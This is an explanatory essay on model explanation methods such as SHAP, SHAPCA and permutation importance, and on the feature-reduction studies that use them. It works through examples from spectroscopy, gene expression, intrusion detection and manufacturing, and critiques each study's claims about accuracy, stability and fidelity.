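½ ‖X − ZV‖² + α Σ |vₖⱼ|

where X contains the centred spectra, Z the component scores and V the loadings, with a limit on the size of the scores. The first term is the error in reconstructing the spectra, and the second is a penalty on the loadings. A larger α produces more zeros. Zhang and colleagues use α = 1, which is also the default in scikit-learn's *SparsePCA*, a common implementation. Since too many zeros reduce accuracy, they tuned sparse PCA and the classifier together and, among settings with similar accuracy, preferred the sparser ones. For both datasets they arrived at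 ten components.

The classifier receives only these ten scores. It is either a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, or a support vector classifier, which looks for the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin. SHAP then divides the output for a class among the components:

prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₁₀

The exact algorithm for trees computes SHAP values quickly for the forest. The support vector classifier needs Kernel SHAP, a slower method that works for any model by querying it on many combinations of variables. Ten components have only 1,024 combinations, while 1,531 wavelengths have too many to evaluate. The experiments test accuracy and stability, not speed.

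### Projecting the contributions back

A doctor cannot do much with the news that component 4 contributed 0.3. To return to wavelengths, SHAPCA multiplies each component's contribution by the absolute values of its loadings and adds up the results. The value for wavelength j is

Ψⱼ = Σₖ φₖ |vₖⱼ|

Suppose there are three wavelengths and two components, with contributions of 0.3 and −0.1.

| | Wavelength 1 | Wavelength 2 | Wavelength 3 | Total |
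|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.42 |
| −0.1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.28 |

The two contributions added up to 0.2, but the three projected values add up to 0.28, so they no longer account for the prediction. The projection multiplies each contribution by the sum of the component's absolute loadings, which is 1.4 here. If a component has length 1, the squares of its loadings add up to 1, but the absolute values of the loadings usually add up to more. Four loadings of 0.5 give a multiplier of 2, and 100 loadings of 0.1 give 10. A broad component can therefore add five times as much to the map's total as a narrow one with the same contribution.

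A blog post from the Netherlands eScience Center warns more generally that SHAP values translated back from transformed variables probably lose their additivity, and with it their original meaning. An easy repair is to divide by the sum of the absolute loadings. In the example, this gives about 0.17, 0.09 and −0.06, which add up to 0.2 again. But this corrects only the total, and the three numbers are still not the Shapley values of the three wavelengths.

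SHAPCA needs the absolute values of the loadings because the sign of a component is arbitrary. PCA could just as well have returned (−0.8, −0.6, 0) with the sign of every score reversed. The component's contribution would stay the same, but using signed loadings would reverse every sign in the map. Absolute values have a disadvantage when a component measures the difference between two bands, because they give both bands the same sign.

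Zhang and colleagues produce two kinds of map. For a global explanation, they average the component contributions over all the spectra the model assigned to a class, then project the averages. For a single spectrum, they project positive and negative contributions separately, so wavelength 2 in the example would have a value of 0.18 on one map and −0.06 on the other. On both kinds of map, more opaque regions contributed more, and red marks above-average intensity while blue marks below-average intensity.

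The method calculates the colours from the component scores, which it normalises and then multiplies by the signed loadings, rather than directly from the measured spectrum. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, the colour can be wrong. For example, a wavelength might have a loading of 0.6 in each of two components, whose scores are 5 and −2 and whose standard deviations are 10 and 1. The unnormalised scores give an intensity 0.6 × (5 − 2) = 1.8 above average, but the normalised scores give 0.6 × (0.5 − 2) = −0.9, so the map shows blue. Plotting the measured difference from the average would avoid this.

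Sparse PCA also makes the loadings less suitable for back-projection. Ordinary PCA uses the same numbers to compute a score from a spectrum and to reconstruct the spectrum from its scores. In *Variable-Projection Sparse Functional Principal Component Analysis*, Lim, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2026) call the numbers used to compute scores weights and those used for reconstruction loadings, and note that the two generally differ when many of them must be zero. Scikit-learn's sparse components need not be at right angles, so the software finds the scores with a least-squares fit.

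If the nonzero loadings in the example are all positive, raising the intensity at wavelength 1 by one unit raises the first score by about 0.92 and lowers the second by about 0.33, even though wavelength 1 has a loading of zero in the second component. The first score rises to fit the new intensity, but this also raises the fitted value at wavelength 2, so the second score falls to compensate. Although wavelength 1 affects the second score, SHAPCA gives it no share of the second component's contribution.

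Lim and colleagues estimate the two sets separately and make the weights sparse, so regions of the spectrum with zero weight do not affect the score. On Raman spectra, their method reconstructed new data almost as well as its non-sparse counterpart, and several of the main features matched known bands of adenine. Sparse components can therefore keep most of the signal, though good reconstruction does not guarantee a good diagnosis.

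### Lower accuracy, higher agreement

Zhang and colleagues ran each classifier 100 times, with the following average accuracy on test data.

| Classifier | Raman, all wavelengths | Raman, ten components | Reflectance, all wavelengths | Reflectance, ten components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.740 | 0.723 | 0.945 | 0.936 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.757 | 0.681 | 0.993 | 0.972 |

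Sparse PCA lowered accuracy in all four comparisons. On the Raman data, the forest lost 1.7 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of either accuracy figure (about 2.5 points). The support vector classifier lost 7.6 points, clearly more than chance would explain. On the reflectance data, its error rate rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

The study uses the forest for its maps because SHAP is faster and more stable for trees, but the support vector classifier with all wavelengths was the most accurate model on both datasets. The forest on ten components is 3.4 points less accurate than that classifier on Raman data and 5.7 points less accurate on reflectance data, where its error rate is 6.4% instead of 0.7%. On Raman data, half of the loss comes from choosing the forest, which is easier to explain, and half from sparse PCA. On reflectance data, the choice of model accounts for 4.8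 of the 5.7 points.

The reflectance accuracies would probably be lower on new specimens. The researchers kept each patient's Raman spectra together in either the training or the test data, but they split the reflectance data by individual spectrum. According to Li and colleagues, the 5,215 reflectance spectra come from 227 specimens, measured at points about 5 mm apart, and the 215 cement spectra come from only three specimens. For most test spectra, the training data therefore includes similar spectra from the same specimen. This overlap exists both with and without PCA, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than the accuracies.

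To measure agreement, Zhang and colleagues trained each model five times on different parts of the training data and had SHAP explain the same test set each time. They then compared every pair of maps using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aⱼbⱼ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine between two maps is 1 if they have the same shape, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The table shows some of the averages.

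| Explanation | Forest, SHAP | Forest, SHAPCA | Support vector, SHAP | Support vector, SHAPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raman, healthy class | 0.715 | 0.820 | 0.370 | 0.458 |
| Raman, PML class | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.437 | 0.567 |
| Raman, single spectra | 0.573 | 0.622 | −0.068 | 0.242 |
| Reflectance, muscle | 0.694 | 0.992 | 0.340 | 0.784 |
| Reflectance, bone cement | 0.334 | 0.971 | 0.150 | 0.978 |
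| Reflectance, single spectra | 0.691 | 0.982 | 0.371 | 0.459 |

SHAPCA has the higher cosine similarity throughout. Pearson correlation results are similar, except for cortical bone with the support vector classifier, where the correlation fell from 0.748 to 0.706. The gains are largest for reflectance, which the researchers attribute to broader peaks and a larger dataset. For single Raman spectra, the case closest to explaining a result to a patient, the forest improved by only 0.05, to 0.622, so two retrained forests can still produce noticeably different explanations for the same prediction.

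The researchers suspect that the support vector classifier does worse partly because Kernel SHAP relies on sampling. This explanation is less convincing for SHAPCA, because a budget of 1,024 covers every combination of ten components. If the software evaluated them all, the remaining disagreement must come from the retrained models, their components or the background data that SHAP uses to fill in missing variables.

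### Whether agreement shows fidelity

Bone cement had the largest improvement with the forest, from 0.334 to 0.971. Zhang and colleagues explain that cement looks so different from tissue that many parts of the spectrum are enough to identify it, so the choice of wavelengths is almost random. If five forests rely on different wavelengths, ordinary SHAP should give five different maps. Nearly identical maps would be easier to read but would describe those forests less accurately.

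A more stable explanation can be further from the intended one. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions repeatedly with different random samples of background data. In one example, two SHAP runs on the same loan refusal shared none of their top three reasons. Replacing the random samples with a few cluster centres made the runs more alike, but the explanations sometimes differed sharply from those calculated with the full training data.

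Projecting through a few components also creates some agreement by itself. With only one component, every map would be a multiple of the same absolute loadings, so any two would have a cosine of 1 or −1, whatever the classifiers had learned. With ten components, each map is a weighted combination of ten shapes. The classifier determines the weights, but the shapes come from sparse PCA, which never uses the diagnoses. If the five training runs produce similar components, all the maps combine similar shapes.

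Overlap between components can also make two models' projected maps more similar than their component contributions. Suppose one model uses only the first component of the earlier example and another uses only the second. Their component contributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, but their projected maps are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.36.

Comparing single wavelengths has the opposite bias. Two models that use the same peak at adjacent wavelengths can have a cosine of 0, though a chemist would consider their explanations identical. A fairer comparison with SHAPCA would first add up the ordinary SHAP values within each band. A random baseline would also help, and could be made, for instance, by shuffling the ten contributions before projecting them. Hwang and colleagues use random baselines to judge whether a given amount of disagreement is large. Without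 one, readers cannot tell how much of the 0.820 for healthy Raman spectra reflects what the models learned.

The maps match known chemistry. For bone marrow, they highlight wavelengths around 1200 and 1700 nm, where fat absorbs light. For bone cement, they highlight a region near 400 nm, where haemoglobin would absorb light if it were present, and another near 650 nm, probably because of added pigment. This suggests that the spectra contain useful information, but it is weaker evidence of how the classifier works. In the reflectance data, Li and colleagues found the largest variations near such absorption features. Because PCA components capture variation, they will tend to emphasise these regions whether or not the classifier depends on them.

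One could test fidelity by altering the highlighted bands in a spectrum, running it through sparse PCA and the classifier again, and checking whether the prediction changes more than when other bands are altered. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test. Even a good result would apply only to the model with ten components, not to a classifier that uses all wavelengths.

If both support vector classifiers were tested on the same Raman spectra, the 7.6-point gap between their published accuracies means that their predictions differed on at least 7.6% of the spectra, so the reduced classifier's fidelity to the full one is at most 92.4%. It could be much lower, because the two may also make different mistakes. For the forests, the corresponding limit is 98.3%.

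### Components without units

*Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (Salih, 2024) raises two objections to explaining models through PCA. First, a component that mixes body weight with other measurements has no unit, so a doctor cannot use it to tell a patient how much one extra kilogram raises the risk of heart disease. Second, PCA spreads each variable's role over several components, so translating the result back to the original variables cannot show precisely how each one contributed. Salih considers feature selection more suitable for medicine, provided that both clinical knowledge and statistics guide it.

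The first objection matters less for spectra because every variable is an intensity on the same scale. The second applies fully. In the earlier example, wavelength 2 belongs to one component that raised the prediction and another that lowered it.

A linear reduction can also be treated as part of the model. If W contains its weights and h is the classifier, the full model is f(x) = h(Wx), where x is the original spectrum. SHAP can then explain f in terms of wavelengths, so nobody has to interpret the components. *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2025) makes PCA the first layer of a neural network. As long as that layer's weights stay fixed, the network makes the same predictions as one trained on the components. Training then adjusts the layer, so it is no longer PCA, but SHAP still applies to the original inputs.

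Explaining f directly brings back the cost of handling 1,531 variables. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, offer a cheaper way. They compare the input x with a reference input b and pass the contributions back one step at a time. For a linear reduction, their rule is

ψⱼ = Σₖ φₖ · wₖⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ) / (zₖ(x) − zₖ(b))

Here zₖ is the score on component k. Each wavelength receives a share of φₖ equal to its share of the change in that score. The shares add up to 1, so the total stays the same. The method repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results.

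Suppose the two scores in the earlier example are weighted sums, with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the spectrum exceeds the reference by (1, 2, 1). Both scores then rise by 2. Wavelength 1 accounts for 0.8 of the rise in the first score, or 40%, so it receives 40% of the first component's 0.3, which is 0.12. Wavelength 2 receives 0.18 from the first component and −0.06 from the second, for a total of 0.12. Wavelength 3 receives −0.04 from the second component. The three values add up to 0.2.

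This rule also depends on the measured spectrum. If the intensity at wavelength 1 were the same as in the reference, swapping the two intensities could not affect the prediction, and the rule would give wavelength 1 a value of zero. SHAPCA would still give it 0.24, because the loadings are the same for every spectrum.

The method of Chen and colleagues can handle a linear step followed by decision trees, as in SHAPCA's forest model. It uses the actual weights, so the mismatch between weights and loadings in sparse PCA would not matter. If the classifier is nonlinear, the results only approximate the Shapley values of the wavelengths, but they still add up correctly. Chen and colleagues found their method about ten times faster than methods that work for any model. Their method resolves the objection about units, but it does not restore the accuracy lost by reducing the spectrum to ten components.

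### Grouping wavelengths into zones

Contreras and colleagues avoid that loss by leaving the model unchanged and using fewer units in the explanation. They divide the 584 wavenumbers of their oil spectra into 22 zones, with boundaries at the valleys between peaks. To remove a zone, they replace it with the same stretch of another spectrum and run the result through the original network. The 22 zones have about 4.2 million combinations, which is still a lot, but far fewer than 584 separate wavenumbers would have.

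For the sesame oil sample, the network's output was 0.915, compared with an average of 0.106. The nine most important zones accounted for 89% of this difference. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35% or 43% for the nine most important wavenumbers, because nine zones are 41% of all the zones. The peak at 1661 cm⁻¹ shows a clearer improvement, because the large contributions of opposite sign become a single value. The three most important zones also contained the peaks identified in the analysis of single wavenumbers.

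The values of all 22 zones add up to the full difference of 0.809, so zones keep the additivity that SHAPCA loses. They could also explain the support vector classifier with all wavelengths, which would keep its Raman accuracy of 0.757. SHAPCA has an advantage when a substance produces several separate peaks, as fat does in bone marrow, because a component can combine peaks that zones count separately.

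Inserting part of another spectrum into a zone can create an abrupt jump at the boundary, which makes the input out of distribution. A single value for a zone also hides any opposing effects inside it, and moving the boundaries changes the values. But users can draw the boundaries based on what they know about the chemistry.

The match between important zones and known peaks is too weak to support Contreras and colleagues' conclusion that their network uses adequate information and has no bias. The peaks are typical of oils and fats in general, and the network recognised only 37% of the grape seed oil spectra in the test set. They also compare the methods mainly through plots and do not measure agreement between retrained networks. Zhang and colleagues do measure agreement, but they compare SHAPCA only with SHAP on single wavelengths. Zone values for the same classifiers would show whether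 grouping neighbouring wavelengths is enough to stabilise explanations, without training a less accurate model.

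## Gene and network data cut to the most important features

Spectra can be explained in zones because neighbouring wavelengths carry similar information. The columns of a gene table usually have no meaningful order, so an alternative is to keep only the genes that matter most to a model. In *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for High Dimensional Datasets*, Karim, Shajalal and colleagues (2022) did this for four datasets with between 54 and 20,531 features, then explained the black-box model through a surrogate that used only the selected features. Later studies of network traffic and 3D printing measured how much accuracy was lost through such cuts. Accuracy does not show whether the smaller model still works like the original.

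### From 20,531 genes to a list of rules

The largest dataset records the activity of 20,531 genes in 33 types of tumour. The others concern indoor positioning from Wi-Fi signals (523 features), health advice based on symptoms (123) and forest cover (54).

For each dataset, Karim and colleagues trained a neural network built around an autoencoder. One half of an autoencoder, the encoder, compresses each record into a shorter list of numbers called an embedding, and the other half, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the record from it. A classifier then predicts the class, such as the tumour type, from the embedding. Training minimises

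a · reconstruction error + b · classification error

where a and b set the balance between the two goals. Unlike PCA, this kind of reduction can follow curved patterns and takes the classes into account. For the two largest datasets, an embedding of 5–7% of the original size lost little that the classifier needed. For the genes, that is still about 1,000 to 1,400 numbers.

The researchers ranked the features in two steps, which they call probing and perturbing. Probing adds an attention layer that learns a weight for each number in the embedding, and the largest weights determine the top k features. Perturbing changes one feature's value while keeping the others the same, and measures how much the network's error changes.

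The paper does not explain how attention weights become a ranking of genes. Each weight belongs to one number in the embedding, which can depend on many genes. To save time, the researchers perturbed only the top k features, so this check could reveal a gene that was ranked too high but not an important one left out of the top k. They also do not report k, so readers cannot tell how many of the 20,531 genes remained.

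The surrogate is a decision tree, a random forest or XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the last two are hard to read, but argue that one can extract single trees from them. Each path from the root of a tree to a leaf gives a rule. The researchers discard rules that cover few cases or are often wrong, and combine the rest into an ordered list. They also look for counterfactuals, the smallest changes to an input that would change the predicted class.

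In one example, the surrogate gives a sample a 55% probability of colon cancer and a 29% probability of breast cancer. The gene TFAP2A contributes 0.29 towards colon cancer. The researchers conclude that without this gene the probability of colon cancer would fall to 26%, and breast cancer would become the prediction. But they get the 26% by subtracting 0.29 from 55%, instead of running the model again. If the 0.29 is a Shapley value, the subtraction can give the wrong answer. In the earlier rent example, the full estimate is 2,000 euros and size has a Shapley value of 600 euros, so subtraction gives 1,400 euros, but the estimate without size is 1,200 euros.

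### What the surrogate scores compare

The table shows the main results. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, both measured here against the true classes.

| Dataset | F1, black-box model | F1, network on PCA components | R², XGBoost surrogate | Rule fidelity, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.933 | 93.45% |
| Indoor positioning | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.914 | 90.25% |
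| Health advice | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.942 | 91.38% |
| Forest cover | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.943 | 94.36% |

The autoencoder network is clearly more accurate, as measured by F1 score, than a network trained on PCA components. The paper does not report the surrogates' accuracy on their selected features or any running times, so it does not show how cutting features affected accuracy or how much time it saved.

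The other two columns are harder to interpret because Karim and colleagues trained the surrogate on the true classes instead of the black-box model's predictions. They used the black-box model only to choose the surrogate's features. The surrogate is therefore a second model for the same task, and two good models often agree because both are right. If one is right 94% of the time and the other 90%, and their errors are unrelated, they agree on at least 85% of cases.

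R² is meant for models that predict a number, but tumour types are categories. If the researchers numbered the types from 1 to 33, confusing types 1 and 2 would add 1 to the squared error, while confusing types 1 and 33 would add 1,024. Calculating R² from predicted probabilities would avoid this problem, but the paper does not say which method they used.

An anonymised version of *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for high-dimensional Datasets* (2024) defines rule fidelity as the share of cases on which the rules agree with the surrogate, so the measure does not involve the black-box model. Suppose the surrogate matches the black-box model on 90% of the gene samples. Rules that match the surrogate on 93.45% of them could then match the black-box model on as few as 83.45%.

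The two versions also report identical rule fidelities, to two decimal places, even though one uses XGBoost as the surrogate and the other uses extremely randomised trees. In the anonymised version, the decision tree for indoor positioning has both a rule fidelity and an R² of 86.16, each with a standard deviation of 1.72, although the two metrics measure different things. At least some of the figures are probably errors, so they are weak evidence that the method works.

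*$\phi$-Table* (2025) describes a sounder form of the same design. It also uses SHAP to choose the top k features, but then fits the surrogate to the black-box model's output, so a good fit shows that the surrogate approximates that model. The surrogate is simple enough to report as a table of coefficients. However, a feature can be important without having a stable positive or negative coefficient, for example if both high and low values raise the prediction.

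### What feature cuts cost in intrusion detection

Intrusion detection systems classify network traffic as normal or part of an attack. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 ways of reducing the features of such traffic, using four public datasets.

For the methods based on explanations, they ranked features by their average absolute contribution over 5,000 records. They then removed features until a small random forest lost more than 0.01 in macro-F1, the average F1 score with every class counted equally. They retrained four types of classifier on the remaining features and compared each with the same classifier trained on all the original features. This comparison uses weighted F1, in which common classes count for more. The table gives the median change across classifiers and datasets.

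| Method | Dimensions removed | Change in weighted F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 80.6% | −0.69 |
| SHAP, neural network | 86.5% | −1.88 |
| Protocol-aware SHAP, neural network | 85.3% | −0.68 |
| Protocol-aware integrated gradients, neural network | 90.5% | −0.89 |
| LIME, random forest | 54.4% | −1.04 |
| LIME, neural network | 59.1% | −1.15 |
| Protocol-aware LIME, random forest | 86.0% | −2.91 |
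| Protocol-aware LIME, neural network | 84.3% | −4.27 |

Integrated gradients explains a neural network by adding up how sensitive its output is to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The protocol-aware versions of LIME and integrated gradients try to avoid impossible inputs. For instance, some flags exist only in TCP traffic, but ordinary LIME may switch them on for other traffic. Protocol-aware LIME repairs such records before querying the model. Protocol-aware integrated gradients starts from a real training record near the decision threshold instead of an input of all zeros.

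A change of −0.69 would lower a weighted F1 of 95.00 to 94.31. PCA and protocol-aware SHAP differ by only 0.01 points, which is negligible, so the advantage of protocol-aware SHAP is that it leaves fewer inputs. From 100 features, PCA would leave about 19 inputs, protocol-aware SHAP about 15 and protocol-aware integrated gradients about 10. The two protocol-aware methods also keep named features, so a monitoring system can stop collecting the others. With PCA, it still has to measure every feature to calculate the components.

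The LIME figures are harder to compare because the cuts differ in size. Ordinary LIME loses less than the protocol-aware version but removes far fewer features. When the cuts are similar in size, protocol-aware LIME on the neural network loses about six times as much as protocol-aware SHAP. Its results also vary widely, with an interquartile range of 8.12 points, so the median of −4.27 is of little use for predicting the result on a particular system.

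A small drop in weighted F1 can hide a serious failure. If an attack makes up 0.5% of the traffic and its F1 falls from 0.9 to 0, weighted F1 falls by only 0.45 percentage points. Macro-F1 would reveal this, but El-Mahmoud and colleagues use it only to decide when to stop removing features with the small forest.

The change in weighted F1, which they call a fidelity cost, measures accuracy, because it compares the full and reduced classifiers with the true classes and not with each other. Other results in the study suggest that this distinction matters. Across 66 pairs of model and explanation method per dataset, the five highest-ranked features overlapped by only 17–32% on average. Rankings that differ this much can still lead to small losses in weighted F1, presumably because many features carry similar information.

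### Choosing sensor features for 3D printing

SHAP also did better than PCA in a manufacturing study. In *Automated Data Engineering and Feature Selection*, Valizadeh Sotubadi, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2026) predicted whether a 3D-printed part would warp. They recorded vibration, sound, strain and temperature during 217 prints and derived 33 features from these signals, the printer settings and the material.

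They trained each model ten times, averaged the SHAP values and tried the top 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 features as well as the full set. The best model, a random forest, used the top 20. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random warped part above a random unwarped one, rose from 0.9248 to 0.9731. But the test set had only about 43 prints, a fifth of the 217, and the number of unwarped parts the model misclassified fell from three to one. Feature selection made some of the other models perform worse.

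The researchers compared SHAP with PCA and with mutual information, which measures how much a feature on its own reveals about the outcome. SHAP always scored highest, though mutual information came close with 20 or more features. PCA was usually far behind. This ranking is plausible because PCA never uses the outcome, and mutual information misses features that matter only in combination.

The size of the advantage is unclear, because the comparison uses a reward calculated from accuracy and F1:

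reward = ½ [s(accuracy − 0.9) + s(F1 − 0.9)], where s(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) − 0.5

Even a perfect model would score only about 0.025, yet the study reports a maximum of 0.2 for SHAP in this comparison and a mean of 0.51 elsewhere, so the software must have used a different formula. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but nobody can convert the differences between their scores into accuracy.

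SHAP and mutual information selected largely different features. Their top five had no features in common, and their top ten shared about 30%, which is close to the overlap of about a third expected from two random selections of ten out of roughly 30 features.

Another doubt is that, according to the published algorithm, the researchers calculated SHAP values on test data and chose the number of features with the highest test accuracy. They write that they kept the prints behind the AUC figures separate, but the algorithm does not show this. *Using Machine Learning to Investigate Predictors of Fasting Blood Glucose* (2026) handles this more clearly by selecting features with SHAP on the development data only and using SHAP on the test data only to interpret the final model.

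### Explaining a model with features that an explanation chose

Separating the data prevents inflated accuracy, but the explanation is still circular if an analyst uses SHAP to choose features, trains a new model on them, and then uses SHAP to explain that model. The chosen features are bound to look important because the model has no others. Shapley values are additive, so any credit that the dropped features would have received goes to the chosen ones.

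An explanation of a retrained model does not apply to the original. If a lender's model uses postcode but postcode ranks just below the cutoff, the retrained model leaves it out. Someone who relied on an accurate explanation of the retrained model to check the lender's model for discrimination would then get a false answer.

The ranking may also be wrong. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows, using an example with ring-shaped data, that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every case in the data and still affect the model's predictions.

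A hypothetical machine has two settings, A and B, and a pressure reading of −1, 0 or +1. Half of the records have setting A, with readings split equally between −1 and +1. The other half have setting B and a reading of 0. The model returns the pressure under setting A and −3 times the pressure under setting B, so the model's output equals the pressure for every record.

For the record with setting A and a pressure of +1, the most common form of SHAP fills in missing values at random from the data.

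| Known variables | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Pressure only | (1 − 3) / 2 = −1 |
| Setting only | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

Pressure lowers the output by 1 if it is added first and raises it by 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0 and the setting receives all the credit. The same calculation gives pressure a value of 0 for the other records too, so an analyst would drop it. But the setting alone does not determine whether the output is +1 or −1.

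This happens because SHAP evaluates the model at a pressure of +1 under setting B, a combination that never occurs in the data. As a simple remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating SHAP values. The shuffled data then include records with setting B and a pressure of +1, for which pressure has a SHAP value of −2. The researchers prove that if a feature's average absolute SHAP value is small on the shuffled data, removing the feature has little effect on the model. The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, however accurately it approximates the exact values.

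Shuffling creates the kind of impossible network records that El-Mahmoud and colleagues try to avoid. It is still the cautious way to decide which features to drop, because at worst the analyst keeps a feature that matters only for impossible inputs. But the guarantee applies to only one feature at a time. If 20,000 genes each add 0.0001 to a prediction, dropping all of them changes it by 2.

*MinShap* (2026) points out that the usual practice of ranking features by SHAP and applying a threshold generally lacks statistical guarantees. SHAP measures a feature's average contribution rather than what it adds once all the others are known, so two identical sensors can both rank highly even though either would be enough.

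### Equal accuracy, different predictions

In *Feature Reduction in Random Forests with SHAP-Based Importance Scores*, Plechta removed the lowest-ranked features step by step from three datasets. On company bankruptcy data, going from 95 features to one cut training time from 993 to 12.5 seconds and lowered accuracy only from 96.7% to 96.5%.

The accuracy figures do not show that the other 94 features were unimportant to the full model. Among 1,000 companies, the full model would make 33 errors and the reduced one 35. The models could disagree on as few as two companies, if their errors overlapped as much as possible, or as many as 68, if they did not overlap at all. Plechta also reports only accuracy, and because bankruptcy is usually rare, a model that never predicts it might score about as well.

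On a manufacturing-defect dataset, accuracy stayed near 96% as the number of features fell from 16 to four, then dropped to 93% with three and 83% with two. Plechta warns that SHAP values may not fully capture interactions between features, and that retraining can change a model's behaviour even when its accuracy stays the same.

Two models that agree on every case may still rely on different features. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) notes that SHAP values can change substantially when the model changes only slightly. A more direct test would keep the full model, replace the supposedly unimportant features with values from other records, and count how often its predictions change. If they rarely change, the short list describes the full model reasonably well, at least for that kind of data. None of the accuracy comparisons above includes this test.

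### Fast explanations without fewer features

Reducing the features may be unnecessary if the only aim is to save time. In the intrusion study, ordinary integrated gradients explained a neural network's prediction in 0.7 milliseconds using all the features, compared with 65 milliseconds for SHAP. The protocol-aware versions took 55 and 829 milliseconds, respectively.

Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, build the explanation into the model. Their ShapPFN is a tabular foundation model, a network that learns from many artificial tables and can then make predictions on a new table without further training. It calculates each prediction as a base value plus one contribution per feature. Training switches off groups of features and penalizes the model if the contributions do not match the resulting change in the prediction, which pushes the contributions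 towards Shapley values.

On 14 datasets, Kernel SHAP took an average of 610 seconds to explain 50 predictions, while ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds. Two slow datasets account for three quarters of Kernel SHAP's total time, so the geometric mean speed-up of about 1,400 times is more informative than the ratio of the averages. ShapPFN's contributions matched Kernel SHAP's with an R² of 0.963, which fell to 0.179 without the penalty, so a model whose contributions add up correctly does not automatically produce Shapley values.

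ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so a bank that wants to use it would have to replace its current model, just as it would if it retrained on fewer features. Across a larger set of prediction tasks, ShapPFN had an average AUC of 0.848, the same as a similar model without built-in explanations but below the leading model's 0.872. Sena and Azevedo trained it on tables with two to five features. They checked its explanations only on small tables because Kernel SHAP was too slow for larger ones. There is no evidence yet that ShapPFN could explain predictions based on thousands of genes.

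*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that estimates Shapley values for an existing model without querying it. The method needs only a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. For random forests on 11 datasets, the correlation between its estimates and the exact values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. The estimates got worse as the number of features grew, and the researchers say the method does not scale reliably to data with many features.

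More training may not solve this, because predictions alone do not determine the Shapley values. ExplainerPFN can only estimate which explanation is most likely for data of that kind. Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore recommend it for initial checks when nobody can query the model. If even a little access is possible, a few real explanations often work better. Another tabular model given ten exact explanations per dataset had a higher correlation than ExplainerPFN on seven of the 11 datasets.

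## Weather models with correlated features removed

The cuts to gene and network data removed low-ranked features, but rankings can mislead when features are correlated, because importance is divided unpredictably between features that carry the same information. Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2*, removed many correlated features from four weather models and measured how this affected the explanations. Explanations from different methods then agreed much more closely, partly because some of the features on which they had differed were gone.

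### Shuffling one variable at a time

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one variable stops carrying useful information. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001, and *Permutation Feature Importance* describes a version for any model:

1. Measure the trained model's error on new data.
2. Shuffle one variable's values among the records and leave the other variables as they are.
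3. Run the same model on the shuffled data, without retraining it, and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second. The difference is the variable's importance.
5. Repeat the shuffle several times, average the results, and move on to the next variable.

Suppose a model perfectly predicts the temperature of a road as T + 0.6W, where T is the air temperature and W is the wind, both standardised and independent. Shuffling T replaces each value with an unrelated one, which raises the mean squared error by 2, twice the variance of T. Shuffling W raises it by 0.6² × 2 = 0.72, so air temperature ranks first.

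If we add a second thermometer with almost identical readings, the retrained model might use the average of the two. Shuffling either thermometer's readings would then change the predictions only half as much, because the other still supplies the temperature. The error would rise by 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. Wind would now rank first, although temperature affects the road as before. With ten thermometers, each would have an importance of only 0.02.

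The result depends on how the model divides the weight among the correlated features. The following models make nearly the same predictions because the weights in each add up to 1.

| Weights of the two thermometers | Importance of the first | Importance of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and −2 | 18 | 8 |

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derive the importance of two standardised, normally distributed predictors that are equally good. If each has a correlation of τ with the outcome and the two have a correlation of c with each other, the importance of each is

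2 (τ / (1 + c))²

When two predictors each have a correlation of τ = 0.6 with the outcome, the permutation importance of each falls from 0.72 when they are uncorrelated (c = 0) to 0.20 when the correlation between them is c = 0.9. An independent third predictor with a correlation of only 0.4 with the outcome has an importance of 0.32, so it would outrank both at c = 0.9.

The scikit-learn demonstration *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* describes a random forest that is 97% accurate on breast cancer data, but shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 1.2 percentage points. A new forest that uses one feature from each correlated group is also 97% accurate.

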